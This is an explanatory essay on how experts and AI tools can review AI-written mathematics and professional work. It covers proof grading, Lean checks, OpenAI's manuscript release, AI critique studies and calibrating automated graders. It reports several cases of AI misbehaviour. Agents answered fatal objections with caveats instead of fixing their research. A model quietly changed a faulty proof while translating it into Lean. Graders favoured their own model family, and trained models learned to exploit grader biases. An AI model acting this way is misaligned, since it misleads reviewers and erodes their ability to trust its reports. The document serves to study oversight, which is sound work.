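The agents had asked AI reviewers for feedback throughout. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. However, it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A reviewer of AI-written research should therefore say which objection would be enough to reject the paper if the agent didn't address it.

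### How graders take a proof apart

A proof needs a different kind of review from an experiment, because a single false step can invalidate the whole argument. Graders usually divide a proof into the statement, the intermediate results (lemmas) and the steps that connect them. They check that each step follows from earlier ones and that every outside theorem applies. If a step fails, they ask whether the author can repair it.

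Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a wrong proof of a true claim. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof uses the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the assertion that both factors are nonnegative. A grader can refute the first step by setting *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1 but the supposed factorisation equals −1. The second step is also wrong, since *x* − 1 is negative when *x* is below 1. The claim is still true, because the correct factorisation is (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The grader should reject the proof, accept the theorem and note that the repair is easy.

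First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, applies this sort of grading to AI systems. The mathematicians take the problems from their own research and keep the solutions private until the test ends. Nobody formally graded the first batch, in February 2026. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, and after expert feedback it considered at least five likely to be correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the feedback overturned one attempt OpenAI had been confident about.

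*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) is a formal benchmark in which two or three mathematicians refereed each of 39 solutions from four AI systems, giving journal-style verdicts from "essentially flawless" to rejection. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Of the 16 solutions examined in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), 13 were flawed, and these contained 24 errors in total. That is almost two errors per flawed proof, so a referee who stops at the first error will often leave another for the reviser to find.

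The choice of grader also matters here. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems in the second batch. An AI verifier gave nine of those passes, and the tenth was a partial result. These passes are not comparable with passes from expert referees.

For the third batch, in October 2026, 30 experts reviewed anonymised solutions from five systems. They gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution instead of a single verdict, so a correct but unreadable proof could now get a low mark for exposition. A wrong proof could score below zero for correctness, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero.

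The penalty gives AI systems a reason not to waste referees' time. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *p*. A system that thinks its proof has a chance *c* of being right gains on average by submitting it only if

*c* > *p*/(1 + *p*)

If the penalty for a wrong proof is 1 point, the AI should submit only proofs it estimates are more likely right than wrong, but if there is no penalty, it should submit everything.

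### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, and referees don't need to recheck the steps.

A person still has to check that the formal statement is the one the paper claims. A theorem can be true for an uninteresting reason. Suppose someone formalises the claim about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with the extra condition that *x*² is negative. No real number meets this condition, so Lean would accept a proof that says nothing about the original problem. The reader should look for:

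- conditions in the formal theorem that the paper doesn't mention
- a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper
- definitions that differ from the ones mathematicians normally use
- extra axioms, or steps that the author has marked as unproved.

Checking that a formal statement matches a paper's claim can take much less time than refereeing the paper. A recent 199-page OpenAI paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. An expert could compare those nine lines with the claim in minutes, but would still have to read the paper to understand why the result is true.

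A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. When Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty argument above and asked it for a Lean translation, the model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, which confirms the theorem but not the written argument.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. For another bound, both the formula and the argument differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI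 says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The danger is that another mathematician will cite the paper's lemma, believing Lean has checked it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 problems came with complete Lean proofs. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

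Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs in some of them. Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts detected it.

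Since then, the reviews have mostly come from individual mathematicians judging the papers they chose to read. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

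We can learn little about the error rate from three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody knows how many manuscripts experts have read closely. A random sample would be better evidence than reactions to papers that readers picked for themselves. About 216 of the 372 problems lack a complete Lean proof. If experts refereed 30 of those at random and found serious errors in three, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a wide 95% interval of about 2% to 27%.

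Errors also spread between papers. A claimed result about equations with fractional solutions relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%.

OpenAI arranged the checking in advance for its later announcements. In October it claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* names three outside experts who will lead the review and says OpenAI will fund a conference on the claim. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced by a 1,147-page proof about quantum field theory before anyone publishes it. Withholding the proof spares other mathematicians from reading it if it is wrong, but it also means only the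 committee can look for mistakes.

### Sorting submissions before experts read them

If each of the 216 unverified results took two experts 40 hours apiece to referee, the whole set would take 17,280 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work for one person. The 40 hours are a guess, and a long paper could take far more. With this much material, someone has to decide what experts should read first.

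Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readers could then have started with results whose steps a computer had already checked. But this order would not put the most important work first, because some subjects are much easier to write in Lean than others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. A quick reading by one specialist can therefore considerably reduce the number of papers to review, but a relevant paper may still need a full review.

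Reviewers should also search for earlier work before checking anything in detail. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. A referee could have spent days checking those proofs without noticing that they weren't new.

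AI models can do some of the first checking for errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI check flagged 29 proofs as wrong, and two of the paper's authors with mathematical training confirmed 26 of them. The other three were correct, but the AI judge had compared them with longer human proofs that covered an extra case the statement didn't require. The experts also read a random 18 of the 371 proofs that the AI had classified as valid but different from the human version. This sample was needed because checking only the flagged proofs can't reveal errors that the AI missed. However, it was so small that even if none of the 18 contained an error, the 95% interval for the error rate would extend to about 19%.

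Developers can reduce the reviewing load before submission. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems chosen partly because a program can check the answers, for example by testing whether a proposed object has the required properties. This works only for some kinds of mathematics. For the rest, a journal could require a named person to answer for each paper, as AGMAI's norm implies, and could ask how many problems the system attempted. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how much to infer from the successes.

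It makes sense to start with the remaining papers that other papers depend on. If a referee had caught the sign error in the first of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts, nobody would have needed to read the other two.

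## Using AI to assist reviewers and extend their judgements

Organisers use AI to speed up review in two ways. A model can list possible errors in a paper within minutes, and a person then decides which are real. Experts can also judge a sample of the outputs and leave the rest to an automated grader, which can score thousands of memos overnight.

### AI critiques that a person checks

Two OpenAI studies established the basic method of testing AI critiques by planting a fault and counting who finds it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to write every criticism they could of a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was.

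Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the assisted labellers were not accepting every AI critique. But they edited only 15% of the AI critiques they used, so they mostly kept the model's wording.

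McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because some didn't know the relevant code libraries.

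CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that listed more problems caught more real ones but also included more false and trivial complaints. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete or add comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, though still more than contractors working without it.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second labeller who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second labellers gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some second labellers may also have believed a false critique.

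Newer systems find many planted errors, but they can all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A tool of this kind might well miss the provision in the annex too. Litvak did not count false alarms, so anyone using the systems' combined output could also have a great many wrong objections to check.

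### Trials at conferences

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of AI feedback to reviewers, held at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly chose about half of the conference's reviews to receive feedback. The AI commented on the review rather than the paper, about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. It might ask the reviewer to make a vague criticism more specific, or point to a section of the paper that already answered a question. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the comments.

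Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version came first, preferred the updated review in 89% of 100 cases. These cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so they show the feedback at its best. The updated reviews were also longer, which may partly explain the preference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding useful information.

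The trial is good evidence that AI can prompt reviewers to be more specific, but it did not test whether their criticisms became more accurate. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because to do so it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. Of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. In interviews for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers often called such feedback generic, and many ignored it.

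AAAI, another AI conference, went further in 2026 by testing AI-written reviews of the papers themselves. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people who gave written feedback liked the concrete advice on revision. They also complained that the reviews were too long, contained factual errors and showed a shallow understanding of the field, and warned that they could mislead human reviewers.

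Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 comparing two policies on reviewers' use of AI. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Scores (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6) and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) were almost identical under the two policies, and reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive one. Neither policy allowed AI critiques, so the experiment didn't test their effect. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Organisers should therefore assume that some reviewers will read AI critiques whether or not the organisers supply them.

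### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and average accuracy can hide it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer of three raters. Accuracy was 61.7% when raters saw three candidate answers from a model and 62.5% when they did not, so showing the answers seemed to make little difference.

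The result changes when the questions are split by whether the model was right. On questions the model got wrong, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On those it got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. The raters corrected the model's mistakes on 12.7% of all questions when unaided and on about 7.1% when they saw its suggestions. That is a large loss if the review is meant to catch the model's errors. The raters were not experts, and Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish cause and effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but produced no significant gain when it was wrong.

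What the AI shows reviewers also affects their judgements. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online raters check facts in AI-generated sentences. Showing raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For the change-of-control memo, this would mean showing the lawyer paragraph 6 of Annex C without telling her that the memo is defective. As raters gained practice, however, the search results and quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful, so an organiser should retest whether the assistance helps during a long review.

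To measure over-reliance directly, she can attach planted critiques to control memos:

| Memo | AI critique | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline | Claims that the deadline is wrong | Reviewers who wrongly agree |
| Gives a wrong deadline | Points out the error | Reviewers who accept the correction |
| Omits paragraph 6 of Annex C | Comments only on other passages | Reviewers who notice the omission |

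A randomly chosen control group should review the same memos without critiques. If 5% of that group wrongly object to a correct deadline, compared with 30% of reviewers who see a false critique of it, the critique raised the error rate by 25 percentage points. The false critiques should resemble mistakes the tool really makes, because absurd ones would be too easy to reject.

The omission matters because reviewers may search less carefully once they have a list. Suppose a memo collection has 100 faults and a lawyer working alone finds 50. An AI tool flags 70 of the 100, and she accepts 63 of those. If she still finds half of the 30 unflagged faults, her total is 78. If she checks only the list, her total is 63, which is still more than she would find alone, but she misses 15 faults that she would have found without the tool.

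Asking reviewers to justify their decisions does not reliably stop them from accepting flawed AI suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which students received AI writing advice containing deliberately flawed suggestions. Among students who accepted these suggestions, the most common reason given was vague approval, and some repeated the AI's rationale. If reviewers must instead cite the clause of an agreement that settles the point, they at least have to look at the agreement.

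### Own verdict first, AI critique second

An AI critique cannot influence a reviewer's first verdict if she records it before seeing the critique, but it is less certain that this improves her final verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of products influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before customer reviews than after, while customer reviews had the same influence in either position. The participants were consumers rating products, so this is only indirect evidence about experts.

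Making an initial judgement does not remove the AI's influence on reviewers. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, although two weeks or more had passed and many may have forgotten their original estimates. None of these studies randomly assigned experts to see a written critique before or after judging a professional document.

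Asking lawyers for a verdict before they see the AI's critiques is still worthwhile. On control memos, the organiser can then count how many verdicts changed for better and for worse, as she would after a discussion, and examine the new errors to learn which false critiques are persuasive. If a lawyer sees the critiques from the start, the organiser can't tell which of her errors they caused.

### How closely automated graders match experts

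Even with AI assistance, experts can read only a limited number of outputs. An automated grader can score the rest, provided someone has checked its scores against the experts'.

OpenAI compared HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader with physicians in judging whether responses met the 34 consensus criteria. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which is a modest standard given how often they disagreed. The comparison also left out the far more numerous criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

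GDPval's grader, which is based on GPT-5, chooses between an AI model's deliverable and a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, a little below the experts' 70.8% agreement with one another. If we again ignore ties and assume independent errors, the grader is right about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for an expert. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them reliably, due to limitations such as having no internet access and being able to run only Python code. They still recommend human experts as the main method.

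The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because a grader may make the same mistakes as the reviewers. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of memos and choose the wrong memo in 20 pairs because it is longer. A grader that makes the same choices agrees with the experts on every pair but is right on only 80. Another grader, which ignores length, is right on 76 of the 80 pairs that the experts got right and on 19 of the other 20. It is right on 95 pairs in total but agrees with the experts on only 77. An organiser who chose the grader with the higher agreement would pick the less accurate one. This can happen in practice, since Yang and colleagues cite evidence that both human raters and AI graders respond to superficial features such as length.

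A grader may also favour models from its own family. GDPval's grader agreed less closely with experts when it assessed OpenAI's more capable models. Some decline is expected, because human experts also agree less with each other about stronger models. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on other companies' models, which fits earlier evidence that language models often prefer their own responses. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader scores a system too high or too low, so the organiser also has to compare the grader's average score with the experts' average for each system.

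### Correcting the grader with an expert sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that difference to correct the grader's average. Suppose a grader scores 2,000 memos from 0 to 1 and gives them an average of 0.70. The organiser draws 100 of these memos at random and has experts score them too. On the 100, the grader's average is 0.72 and the experts' is 0.60, so the grader scores 0.12 too high. The corrected estimate for all 2,000 is

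0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

This is slightly below the experts' average of 0.60 because the sampled memos happened to be a little better than the rest. The grader gave the sample 0.72 and the whole collection 0.70.

A grader that always scored exactly 0.12 too high would be ideal for this purpose, because even a small sample would reveal the error precisely. The uncertainty depends on how much the error varies from memo to memo. If the grader's scores have a standard deviation of *g* and the differences between its scores and the experts' have a standard deviation of *d*, the standard error of the corrected estimate is roughly

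√(*g*²/*N* + *d*²/*n*)

where *N* is the number of memos that the grader scores and *n* the number that experts score. Suppose *g* is 0.20, *d* is 0.15 and the experts' own scores have a standard deviation of 0.25:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Experts' 100 scores alone | 0.025 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.016 |
| Corrected, with the grader scoring 4,000 memos | 0.015 |
| Corrected, with experts scoring 200 memos | 0.012 |
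| Corrected, with *d* at 0.30 instead of 0.15 | 0.030 |

The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 0.55 to 0.61. Without the grader, the organiser would need about 255 expert scores to get the same precision. Having the grader score twice as many memos barely narrows the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert sample. If the grader's errors vary too much, as in the last row, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' 100 scores alone, and the organiser should ignore the grader.

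The correction adjusts the grader's average to match the experts' standard, but it does not test whether that standard is right. If the experts all score long memos too highly, the 0.58 includes their error.

To compare systems, the organiser needs a sample of expert grades for each, because the AI grader's error can differ between them. Suppose the grader gives system A an average of 0.70 and system B an average of 0.66. If it scores A 0.12 too high, perhaps because the grader and A belong to the same model family, and B only 0.04 too high, the corrected averages are 0.58 for A and 0.62 for B. Applying A's correction to both would have wrongly left A ahead.

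The sample also goes out of date. Suppose the grader scores routine memos 0.05 too high and memos about cross-border deals 0.40 too high. If 20% of the work is cross-border, the average error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.12. If that share rises to half, the error becomes 0.225, and the old correction leaves the estimate more than 0.10 too high. The organiser should therefore draw a new sample when:

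- a new model writes the outputs
- the grader's model or instructions change
- the rubric or the experts' standard changes
- a new kind of task or client appears.

Some changes go unnoticed, so experts could score 25 random memos a month. If *d* is still 0.15, this would estimate the grader's current error to within about 0.06, which is enough to detect the shift to cross-border work. If developers train a model on the grader's scores, they need experts to score new samples throughout training, because the model will learn to write whatever the grader overrates.

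### Which outputs experts should see

Experts should review a random sample, every output where a mistake would have serious consequences, and as many of the grader's uncertain cases as they still have time for. If they can review 300 of 2,000 memos, the organiser might first draw 100 at random, then add all the high-stakes ones and fill the remaining places with the ones the grader was least confident about.

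For high-stakes outputs, the organiser should set the rule before she sees any grades. If a missed fault costs $20,000 and a specialist's check costs $300, as assumed earlier, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 1.5%. For few graders will there be evidence that the fault rate among approved outputs is that low.

Sending uncertain cases to people can work when the grader's confidence is informative. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs with the same verdict as its confidence. They sent the 280 least certain of 1,918 sentences to human raters, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be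 smaller on new ones.

Shi and colleagues had less success. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better source alone, whether human or AI. Always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for the AI alone, but the model's confidence was too poor a guide to its mistakes. The human raters in both studies were not specialists, so experts might add more. Organisers should test their own routing rules before relying on them.

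The random share is essential because a grader can be confident and wrong. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in the 280 uncertain sentences and the other 125 were in sentences where it was more confident. Experts who checked only the uncertain sentences would have missed more than half of the mistakes. They would also have overestimated the AI's error rate, which was 39.5% in those sentences but 12.3% overall.

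For the same reason, the organiser should correct the grader's average using only the random sample, including any memos in it that are also uncertain or high-stakes. She can also test the other two rules by checking whether they would have selected the faulty memos in the sample. Random checks alone are not enough to prevent rare disasters. If experts find no serious faults in 100 random memos, the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to about 3.6%, or 72 memos in 2,000.
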